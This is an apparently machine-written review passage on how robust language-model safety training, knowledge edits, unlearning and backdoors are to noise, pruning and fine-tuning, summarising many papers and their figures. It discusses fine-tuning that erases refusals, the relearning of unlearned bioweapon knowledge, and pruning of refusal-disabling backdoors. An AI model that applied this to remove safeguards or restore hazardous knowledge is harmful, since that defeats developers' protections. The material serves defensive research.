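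The edge may be less sharp than these plots suggest. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added three increasing amounts of noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The share of answers that a classifier judged unsafe rose gradually, from 8% without noise to 11%, 15% and 22%. They may not have added enough noise to reach the edge, although the largest amount had already raised perplexity from 8.3 to 20.8. The basins for mathematics and general knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B, described earlier, are evidence against Peng and colleagues' view that the basin shape is unique to safety. They based that view on scores in three school subjects, which changed more gradually.

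### Does the basin's score predict the risk?

Peng and colleagues turned the basin into a number, the VISAGE score:

score = average of 100 − S(α), over the sampled α where S(α) < 100.

The score is an average over three random directions, because adding more hardly changed the result. A model that refuses every request at every sampled point scores 100.

As written, the formula leaves out the points where the model refuses nothing, so it measures the basin's depth but reflects little of its width. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond, while another refuses 90% of requests up to α = 0.4. The first scores 100 and the second about 90, although the second can move four times as far. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave width to future work, but *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which uses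 the score to track how alignment drifts during fine-tuning, treats a higher score as a larger basin.

Peng and colleagues claim that the score measures the risk from fine-tuning a model before anyone fine-tunes it. They tested this on two models. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE score | 85.3 | 73.3 |
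| Before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| After 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| After 50 harmful examples | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| After 100 harmful examples | 95.4% | 96.7% |

Llama 2, the model with the higher score, stayed slightly safer each time. But with only two models, chance alone would get the order right half the time, and an ordinary refusal test before fine-tuning already gave the same order. More importantly, ten examples were enough to undo the safety training in both models, and a developer who chose Llama 2 for its score would have gained only four percentage points.

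The score also depends on things other than the weights. The same paper reports two scores for the same Vicuna model, 73.3 and 77.4. Removing the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, lowered an early Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8.

The training data mattered far more than the difference in scores. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples in with the 100 harmful ones, both models kept refusing nearly everything. They interpret this as fine-tuning that stays inside the basin. That description is fair, but the basin around the original model was the same with or without the safe examples, so they couldn't have used it to predict which run would stay inside.

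### Why random directions miss the danger

Peng and colleagues had to plot the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones to show fine-tuning leaving the basin, because the path would have been almost invisible along a random direction. A score built from random directions can miss the effect of fine-tuning for the same reason. The harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B showed that a very short move can destroy safe behavior if its direction is close to the most damaging one.

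*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of this, in which refusals depend on a few sharply curved directions that a random step barely moves the weights along. If training on mathematics is unrelated to safety, its first step should also miss these directions, but the theory explains why later steps might move the weights along them.

A version with two weights shows how. Let a be a weight that does not affect refusals and b one that does, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be −a − cab. At the start, the slope is −1 along a and zero along b, so training moves only a. Once a has grown to t, the slope along b is −ct, and training starts to move b as well. After a time t, b has reached about ½ct². If refusals have curvature λ along b, the damage is

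½λb² ≈ ⅛λc²t⁴.

The damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does 16 times as much. A defense that checks only whether the first step avoids the sensitive directions would miss this damage. The general proof assumes that the original model is optimal for the safety behavior in question and covers only early fine-tuning, so the fourth power is best read as an explanation of why refusals can fail suddenly.

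The theory requires the curvature for refusals to be high and concentrated in a few directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the concentration but not the high curvature. Before safety training, the most sensitive direction in each part of the model accounted for an average of 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Safety training then made the curvature for refusals about 100 times smaller in most layers, which should have made refusals harder to disturb, by the reasoning behind sharpness-aware training. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

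This looks like a clear case of flatness failing to protect a model, but part of the flatness may come from how it was measured. The measure was the squared slope of the log-probability of the desired answer, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident in that answer. For a model that refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, the slope with respect to the difference between the two scores is 1 − p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the squared slope from 0.25 to 0.0025, a factor of 100, while the true curvature, p(1 − p), falls only from 0.25 to about 0.05.

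The same doubt applies to the measurements after fine-tuning. In the MLP output weights of the last layer, measured sharpness rose 11-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues take this as the cause of the collapse, but it could also be a consequence, since a model that has stopped refusing gives refusals a low probability and therefore has steep slopes. Their behavioral result doesn't depend on the sharpness measure. Fine-tuning on harmless examples did similar damage whether their gradients conflicted most with safety, conflicted least, or the examples were chosen at random, so the collapse doesn't require unusual data.

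### Strengthening the safety update

If fine-tuning erodes a few important directions, a developer could strengthen them before releasing the model. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from the safety update, which is the change in a model's weights from before safety training to after it. They used singular value decomposition to split each table of weight differences into directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. In one version of Llama-2-7B, keeping only the six largest directions per table reproduced the refusals of the fully trained model.

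They then measured what share of the total change from the original weights lay in these main directions, before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The share fell every time, but it fell less in models trained on more safety examples, and those models also kept more of their refusals.

The share in the main directions can fall even if fine-tuning did not undo the safety update. Suppose the update has size 3 in the main directions and 4 elsewhere, so its total size is 5 and the share is 3/5 = 0.6. If fine-tuning adds a change of size 12 at right angles to both parts, the total size becomes 13 and the share drops to 3/13 = 0.23, even though the part in the main directions has not changed.

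Changing the directions gives better evidence. Without any training, Perin and colleagues added 1.25 times the main part of the safety update to the model, bringing that part to 2.25 times its original size. They then fine-tuned the ordinary and strengthened versions in the same way. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version answered afterwards.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Strengthened |
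|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Examples that give the model an obedient new identity | 84% | 42% |

Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same, at 37.1% and 36.5%, so the strengthened model could still learn. Perin and colleagues explain the gain by plotting harmful answers around the model, along the safety direction and the average fine-tuning direction. The ordinary model sits in a narrow valley near the unsafe region, and the strengthened one sits in a wider, flatter area further away. This plot is more useful than one made from random directions because one of its axes is the path that fine-tuning takes, but making it required running the fine-tuning first.

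The gain can also be understood as extra margin. If refusals need a safety component of at least 0.5 and fine-tuning removes 0.7, a model that starts at 1 ends at 0.3 and stops refusing, while one that starts at 2.25 ends at 1.55 and still refuses. A larger attack would use up the extra margin. Some results fit this. With longer training on Dolly at a higher learning rate, the most helpful strengthened model answered 33% of harmful requests, compared with 60% for the most helpful ordinary one. At the highest learning rate on GSM8K, strengthening did not help and at one point made things slightly worse.

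The method also worked unevenly across models. Mistral-7B still answered 66% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca, down from 69%. In a Llama model with less safety training, strengthening raised harmful answers after the identity attack from 69% to 81%. Adding too much of the safety update made models write nonsense.

### Do refusals have directions of their own?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five Llama and Qwen models for a small region of weight space specific to safety and did not find one. Their result counts against the idea, which LoX might suggest, that a defense could protect such a region.

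First, they fine-tuned models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the main directions of the safety update. Changes in these directions improved mathematics and increased harmfulness more than changes of the same size in random directions. Any training seems to have a strong effect along the main directions.

They then fine-tuned on mathematics with 20% harmful examples mixed in, and removed the part of the change that lay in the main directions. This reduced both harmful behavior and mathematical performance, whereas a separate safety region would have let them remove the harm and keep the mathematics. Mathematical performance also fell more than when they removed random directions.

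Finally, they compared the main directions of different updates. In models with ordinary chat alignment, the harmful update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the alignment update. This suggests that safety does not have its own region, since training that adds refusals and training that removes them should both have used it.

These findings don't contradict LoX as much as the title suggests. Six directions can be enough to produce refusals even if they also serve other purposes, and LoX strengthens them without trying to separate safety from anything else. The smallest set that Ponkshe and colleagues tested held 1% of the directions, or about 40 in a typical weight table of Llama 2 7B, so they could have missed a set of six used only for safety. LoX doesn't show that its six are such a set, though. The entanglement is mainly a problem for defenses that filter a fine-tuning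 update after training.

Another defense is to freeze the weights that refusals depend on and fine-tune the rest. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) says freezing keeps a model's baseline safety but makes the model less adaptable. But *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites an analysis in which freezing safety-critical neurons did not generally stop later fine-tuning attacks.

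A measurement by Guo and colleagues suggests why. At each layer, they converted the model's internal state into scores for words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. Suppose the original model ends with a score of 3 for refusing and 2 for complying. Fine-tuning can raise the compliance score to 4 through unfrozen weights, and the model then complies even though everything that produces the refusal score is intact. This would also explain why the damage was easy to reverse. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut harmful answers by 50% without changing the weights.

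### Training refusals to tolerate damage

Two defenses from 2026 try to make safety training more tolerant of lesions. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained a model to refuse with the neurons that normally support refusal switched off. They started with the most important neurons and switched off more as training went on, until the model had to refuse without any of them. Then they switched them all back on. The method resembles dropout, but it targets particular neurons instead of random ones.

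They tested each model by removing the neurons its refusals now relied on most. For each request, they took the most harmful answer across several lesion sizes and scored it from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a detailed harmful answer. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Original | After the defense | After the defense, with a lesion three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
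| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

In Gemma, much of the drop in score depended on which neurons were switched off during the extra safety training. The training lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52 with nothing switched off, to 0.50 with random neurons switched off, and to 0.23 with targeted neurons switched off. Switching off all the targeted neurons at the start gave 0.38, probably because the model then had few refusals left to build on.

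The models also tolerated lesions other than the one used in training, which earlier results on dropout gave little reason to expect. Against targeted lesions chosen by a different method, Gemma's score fell from 0.50 to 0.05 and Qwen's from 0.89 to 0.44. The models also refused more disguised requests. Averaged over ten kinds of disguise, Gemma complied with 13% instead of 42%. General abilities changed little, and only one model refused more harmless requests, 4% instead of 2%. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not directly measure how many neurons now carry refusals, so the spreading is inferred from the lesion results.

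They explicitly exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the attacks they defend against, and they did not test harmless fine-tuning either.

Liu and colleagues took a different approach in *Aligned but Fragile*. After 100 ordinary steps of safety training, they added ten steps that use no computed gradient. Each step tries a random change v to the weights in both directions and estimates the slope from the two losses:

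[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β.

The update then moves the weights along v in the direction that lowers the loss. Averaged over many random changes, these updates lower the loss across the neighborhood around θ, which should favor weights that tolerate noise.

The gains were small. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its weights rounded to 4 bits, harmful answers fell from 9.0% to 6.7% by one measure and from 13.7% to 8.3% by another. With moderate weight noise, the damage the method seems best suited to, the rates barely changed. Under stronger noise, restricting the ten steps to the most sensitive layers improved two measures by about a point and worsened the third by a similar amount. The steps hardly altered the unrounded model, whose perplexity went from 9.4069 to 9.4067. Some of the gain under rounding may therefore be luck, because a tiny change can push a weight to a different one of its 16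 possible values.

Liu and colleagues tested rounding, weight noise and activation noise, but not fine-tuning. The nearest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who used a form of sharpness-aware training during fine-tuning itself. This method reduced the early collapse of refusals, as did LoRA, but the protection weakened with more fine-tuning data.

Spreading refusals over more neurons could even make them easier to remove by fine-tuning. Suppose a refusal depends on a signal of 1, supplied either by one neuron with a weight of 1 or by ten neurons with weights of 0.1, all with an activation of 1. Deleting the most important neuron removes the whole signal in the first case and a tenth of it in the second. Now suppose fine-tuning moves the weights a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in the direction that lowers the signal fastest. The single weight falls by 0.5, which halves the signal. The ten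 weights each fall by 0.5/√10, or about 0.16, which lowers the signal by 1.58 and makes it negative. Fine-tuning does more damage in the second case because it can change all ten weights at once. Spreading could still make real refusals more robust to fine-tuning if the extra neurons add to the signal instead of sharing it, as the strengthened directions in LoX do.

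## Do factual edits and unlearning survive fine-tuning?

Unlike safety training, editing and unlearning are meant to change what a model knows. Editing replaces one fact with another, for example to correct an outdated answer. Unlearning is meant to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Fine-tuning often undoes both. A developer would want an edited fact to withstand damage, but unwanted knowledge would be easier to remove if it were fragile.

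### How a located edit works

A located edit changes the few weights that seem to supply a fact. To find them, researchers scramble the subject of a sentence, restore the model's activations one place at a time, and note where this brings back the right answer. For facts about a named subject, this is usually in MLP blocks in the early to middle layers.

Such a block ends in a table of weights W, which turns the block's hidden activations k into its output Wk. The activations act as a key that identifies the subject, and the output carries what the model knows about it. To insert a new fact, the editor finds an output v* that would make the model give the new answer, then changes W so that the subject's key k* produces it. The smallest change that does this is

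W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*).

*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) describes two methods of this kind. ROME makes such a change in one layer, adjusted to disturb other facts less. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. A third method, AlphaEdit, restricts the change to directions that the keys of other facts don't use.

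Suppose the edited subject's key is (0.6, 0.8), another subject's key is (1, 0), and the edit has to raise one output number from 0 to 1. The smallest change adds (0.6, 0.8) to the weights, which also raises the other subject's output by 0.6. AlphaEdit would instead add (0, 1.25), which raises the edited subject's output to 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 without changing the other subject's output.

### Edits after fine-tuning

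In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table gives the success rate of 1,000 edits from zsRE, a set of factual questions, before and after fine-tuning on unrelated commonsense questions.

| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
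| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Full fine-tuning had little effect on the edits in GPT-J, most of which survived, but it erased most of the edits in Llama 2. Developers therefore can't assume that useful edits will last or that fine-tuning will remove malicious ones.

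In GPT2-XL, MEMIT's success rate rose after full fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can block one another, so erasing one lets another work. For example, they edited the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, but the edited model answered "United States" and gave "English" only after fine-tuning.

### Why pretrained facts last longer

Wen and Zhang compared how well edited facts and facts learned in pretraining survive fine-tuning in GPT-2 XL. They inserted 50 false facts with several methods, and all the edits worked at first. They then fine-tuned the model on web text, other facts, film reviews or instructions. After each kind of fine-tuning, the model still gave about 80% of the pretrained facts correctly, but generally a smaller share of the edited ones.

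Redundancy is a possible explanation. Pretraining presents a fact in many wordings and contexts, which could build several routes to the answer, while an edit builds one. But neither team ablated the routes to count them, and spreading an edit over several layers did not clearly help. MEMIT spreads its edits this way, and they lasted less well than ROME's in Wen and Zhang's tests, although MEMIT also inserted ten facts at a time. Because MEMIT divides one change among the layers, each layer holds part of the fact rather than a full copy.

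An edit can also fail when its own weights are intact. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers AlphaEdit had not changed in Llama 2, yet the edits' success rate still fell from 96% to 72% for 100 edits and from 100% to 60% for 1,000. Fine-tuning had presumably changed the keys arriving from earlier layers, or how later layers used the edited layers' output. In the example above, if the subject's key drifts from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the smallest change still gives 0.96, but AlphaEdit's change gives only 0.75.

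This may explain AlphaEdit's heavy losses better than the paper's own account, which is that fine-tuning freely overwrites the directions that other facts don't use. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) points out that training changes a weight in proportion to the input it receives. If unrelated text hardly activates those directions, training on it should hardly change them.

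Drifting keys would also fit Wen and Zhang's results. When they edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. When they edited layer 10 and fine-tuned a window of five layers, the losses were greatest when the window was centered on the edited layer.

Cheng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning only some layers erases more edits than fine-tuning all of them. They give figures of 98% of 100 edits and 91% of 1,000 surviving when all layers are fine-tuned, but these match their main results for GPT2-XL. Using their main results for Llama 2 instead, 61% and 57%, would mean that fine-tuning all the layers erased slightly more edits than fine-tuning only some.

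In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the edits that survived fine-tuning had changed the model's activations more than those that did not. They also tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", while an edit to the obscure "Lecanorales" disappeared. Wen and Zhang chose facts that the model already answered correctly with high confidence, so each false answer had to compete with a strong true one. When an edit fails, the true answer does not always return. One model that had lost the edited answer "Philadelphia" output "London" instead of the original "Paris".

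Facts inserted by MALMEN, a method in which a second network computes the weight changes, lasted about as well as pretrained facts in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. ROME's edits lasted best when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the edits.

### Unlearning and the relearning test

Unlearning usually means training a model further so that it does badly on the unwanted material but stays good at everything else. Gradient difference, for example, raises the loss on the unwanted text while lowering it on other text. RMU, another common method, pushes the model's activations on unwanted material in a random direction.

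In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and check whether the knowledge returns. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tested Zephyr-7B on multiple-choice questions about biological weapons from the WMDP benchmark. Unlearning lowered its accuracy to 26%, about chance level. Fine-tuning it for one pass through 60 examples of the unwanted material raised its accuracy to 63%, close to the original model's 64%.

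This could mean that the examples had taught the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided the problem by using facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of historical events. They divided the facts into five groups of 157, made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five, retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Their measure was

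recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. The model had evidently kept most of what it seemed to have lost. Similarly, Hinton and Sejnowski's damaged network recovered two words that were left out of its retraining.

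For invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% with two of the methods but stayed high with RMU. The result depends on clean data. Retraining did recover unlearned birthdays in the first version of the dataset, which gave some names two different birthdays, according to a correction in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*.

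*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that handle images. Unlearning removed knowledge of invented people and landmarks, which had been added by fine-tuning, much faster than knowledge of real ones. Facts from pretraining thus seem harder to remove, whether by accident or on purpose. Tests that use invented facts will therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

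Unlearned knowledge can return even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on harmless data brings back removed content. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, fine-tuning on the GSM8K math problems raised WMDP accuracy for five of six unlearning methods. But when the author read the model's answers that multiple-choice scoring counted as recovered, only 40% to 47% looked genuine. The others were contradictory or incoherent, so these accuracy figures probably overstate how much usable knowledge returns.

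*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests why relearning is so quick. Suppose the unwanted material activates one direction in a layer with strength 3 and another with strength 1. In a simplified linear model, the speed of training along a direction is proportional to the square of this strength, so unlearning is nine times as fast along the first direction. Retraining on similar material is also fastest along that direction, so it undoes the largest part of the change first.

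### Making the unlearned state flat

One remedy tries to make unlearning hold after small changes to the weights. Fan and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), described earlier as a way to reduce forgetting. If ℓ is a forgetting loss that is low when the model does badly on the unwanted material, the method solves

minimize over θ: max ℓ(θ + δ) + λ × (loss on other material), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

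The inner maximum represents an attacker who can change the weights by any δ of length at most ρ. With SAM's one-step estimate of the worst δ, the first term is approximately ℓ + ρ‖∇ℓ‖, which penalizes large gradients.

The table gives the accuracy of three versions of Zephyr-7B on the WMDP biology questions after relearning. One version used ordinary unlearning, one used unlearning with the forgetting loss averaged over random weight noise, and one used SAM.

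| Relearning | Ordinary | Random noise | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 35% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 58% | 41% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 59% | 55% |

Training a model to stay unlearned under random weight damage gave some protection against fine-tuning, and training it against the worst nearby damage, using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), usually gave more. This supports a link between tolerance to weight damage and survival of fine-tuning, but only for small amounts of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 60 examples, even the SAM-trained model regained more than three-quarters of the accuracy it had lost through unlearning.

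SAM itself reduced general ability only slightly, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, falling from 44% with ordinary unlearning to 42% with SAM. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) compared several methods at the same level of forgetting. Unlearning with SAM scored 41% on MMLU, compared with 58% for the original model and about 54% for three other methods. Choi and colleagues suggest that aggressive robustness may be the cause, but Fan and colleagues' own figures suggest it is the underlying unlearning method. Choi and colleagues also caution that stability under small weight changes does not imply resistance to recovery attacks.

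It isn't settled whether the loss on the forgotten data should be flat. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) got their best results in image classifiers by making the loss on the forgotten images as sharp as possible and using SAM only for the rest. But they tested whether an attacker could tell that an image had been in the training set, which measures privacy rather than resistance to relearning.

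### Moving the behavior into new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that two models can behave alike and still relearn at very different speeds. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. They trained a third model from random weights to copy the same predictions.

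All three models now behaved as if they had never seen Korean. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the one started from random weights took about as long as the English-only model. The same happened with multiplication and division. An unlearned model can therefore pass every test of its outputs while its weights still let it relearn the material faster. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) examine paths between models in weight space and likewise conclude that most unlearning methods work differently from retraining without the data.

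The remedy is distillation, which trains a new model to copy the predictions of an unlearned one. The new model learns only what the unlearned model still shows. Because this costs about as much as training from scratch, Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model instead of starting again, and then repairs the damage by distillation. The damaged weights are

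(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise,

where α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β the strength of the noise. With enough damage, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It also held up over 500 relearning steps, while models unlearned with SAM deteriorated substantially.

UNDO's results were weaker on a full-size model, Gemma-2-2B. Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 and no noise, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP material, but the MMLU score fell by nearly 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They attribute the weaker results to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

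### Never learning the material

Developers can also filter the unwanted material out of the pretraining data. A filtered model can still learn the material later, but it has to learn it from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens and were the most resistant in all but one comparison.

Estimates of data filtering's advantage over unlearning vary. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU regained the ability of an unfiltered model within 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of the unwanted material. A strictly filtered model needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens, seven times as many. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filtered models with 1.8 billion weights needed 1.5 times as many tokens to relearn as RMU models if the filter had removed whole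 documents, and 13 times as many if it had removed only the unwanted tokens. The gap between RMU and filtering grew with model size.

*DETER* (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. This more than doubled resistance to fine-tuning compared with filtering alone.

### When the unwanted knowledge tolerates damage

Fast relearning shows that some knowledge survived unlearning, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was redundant, because a single intact store is enough to make relearning fast. Deeb and Roger built a model in which the first half of the layers stored invented birthdays and only the second half learned to hide them. Hiding them reduced accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

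UNDO gives better evidence that an ability stored in a way that tolerates damage can also be harder to remove deliberately. An α of 0.2 noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean, but slowing the relearning of multiplication and division took an α of at least 0.55, which shrinks every weight by more than half. The hidden multiplication and division abilities may have survived weaker damage, or repairing addition and subtraction may have restored them through shared weights.

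A targeted lesion can survive fine-tuning better if it removes enough of the weights that support the knowledge. Chen and colleagues scored each weight by how much more the model used it for the unwanted material than for other text, then set the highest-scoring weights to zero. They tested this in Llama-3.2-1B on facts about invented authors, scoring from 0 to 1 how much of the text the model could reproduce. After relearning on a mixture of removed and other facts, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 in the pruned model and from 0.11 to 0.74 in a model unlearned with RMU.

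The pruned model's general performance on the same benchmark was 0.46 after relearning, compared with 0.60 for the RMU model. The model had also learned these facts through fine-tuning, which probably made them easier to remove. A pruned 14-billion-weight Qwen model did not recover its pretrained knowledge about cyberattacks after fine-tuning on other text. But pruning had lowered its MMLU accuracy from 79% to 67%, and the fine-tuning text did not include any of the removed material.

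*Beyond Data Filtering* describes SGTM, a method that makes unwanted knowledge fragile by steering it into a reserved set of weights during pretraining. SGTM then deletes those weights. Relearning the knowledge took 350 steps, the same as after strict filtering. Loss on general knowledge was somewhat higher than with filtering, and developers have to choose what to isolate before pretraining.

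## Do backdoors that survive pruning also survive fine-tuning?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a face-recognition network might identify everyone correctly unless they wear a particular pair of sunglasses, in which case it always gives the same wrong name. The oldest pruning defense assumes that a backdoor happens to end up in its own neurons, similar to how SGTM deliberately confines unwanted knowledge. If those neurons are idle on clean inputs (those without the trigger), a defender can remove them without knowing the trigger or harming normal abilities.

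### Removing idle neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this assumption into a defense. They reasoned that a network that learns a backdoor without getting worse at its normal task must have had spare capacity. Earlier work had also found that triggers activate neurons that clean inputs leave idle. Fine-pruning has four steps:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
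2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean inputs has dropped by a set amount.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The experiments pruned only the last convolutional layer of networks that recognize faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Removing the first neurons changed nothing. Removing the next ones disabled the backdoor, and accuracy on clean inputs started to fall only after that. The backdoors failed once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone.

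Liu and colleagues then built versions in which the backdoor used the same neurons as normal behavior. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after each treatment.

| Network and location of the backdoor | Untreated | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, idle neurons | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, idle neurons | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, idle neurons | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |
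| Faces, shared neurons | 100% | Ineffective | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78% | Ineffective | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 90% | Ineffective | 42% | 37% |

"Ineffective" means that pruning could not disable the backdoor without ruining the network. In the face network, for example, accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor began to fail.

In these networks, whether a backdoor survived pruning did not predict whether it would survive fine-tuning. For traffic signs, the backdoor in idle neurons was vulnerable to pruning, but fine-tuning hardly affected it. The backdoor in shared neurons resisted pruning, but fine-tuning cut its success by more than half. The speech network did not show this pattern, and fine-tuning completely removed both face backdoors.

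### Pruning backdoored language models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested pruning on backdoored versions of six language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some backdoors stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and others made its answers strongly negative in tone. The team expected pruning to destroy backdoors before general abilities, because pretraining on varied text should give those abilities many redundant routes through the network, while a short, narrow fine-tuning run might put a backdoor in one small circuit.

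The pruning methods removed attention heads, MLP layers, the smallest weights in the whole model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. Each was tested at pruning levels of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%.

For refusal backdoors, the results fitted the hypothesis. Removing half the attention heads lowered the backdoors' average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers lowered it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Removing half the individual weights lowered the success rate to about 2%, but MMLU accuracy also fell to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

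Sentiment backdoors did not follow this pattern. At 50% structured pruning, which removes whole heads or layers, their success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to about 44%. At 90%, their success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, although the models did no better than guessing on MMLU. Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusal backdoors occupy a sparser circuit than general knowledge, and that sentiment backdoors are at least as widely distributed as general ability.

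A localized backdoor might fail before an ability that is spread across many heads. If the backdoor needs three particular heads, removing a random half of the model's heads leaves all three in place only about one time in eight. An ability that 20 heads support equally would usually keep about half its signal, which may be enough.

Correcting for guessing weakens the evidence for this difference. Guessing alone would score about 25% on MMLU, so a fall from 58% to 44% leaves the model with 58% of its above-chance score. Sentiment backdoors kept almost the same share of their success, 57%, which supports the comparison for sentiment. For refusal backdoors, the same correction makes the gap much narrower but does not close it. The models kept roughly 55% to 61% of their above-chance score, not three quarters, while the backdoors kept 33% to 48% of their success.

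The tests also require different abilities. A refusal backdoor succeeds only if the model writes an answer that carries out the harmful request, whereas MMLU only requires choosing an answer from a list. Shrestha and colleagues found that pruned models often lose the ability to write an answer before they lose the ability to recognize one. Refusal backdoors could therefore seem to fail early even if they were no more localized than general knowledge. A sentiment backdoor only has to produce a gloomy tone, which is probably easier for a damaged model.

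The increase at 90% is the hardest result to interpret, because another language model judged whether each answer was strongly negative, and it may have been judging near-gibberish. The increase would show that the backdoor itself grew stronger only if the same pruned models scored much lower without the trigger.

### Survival under further training

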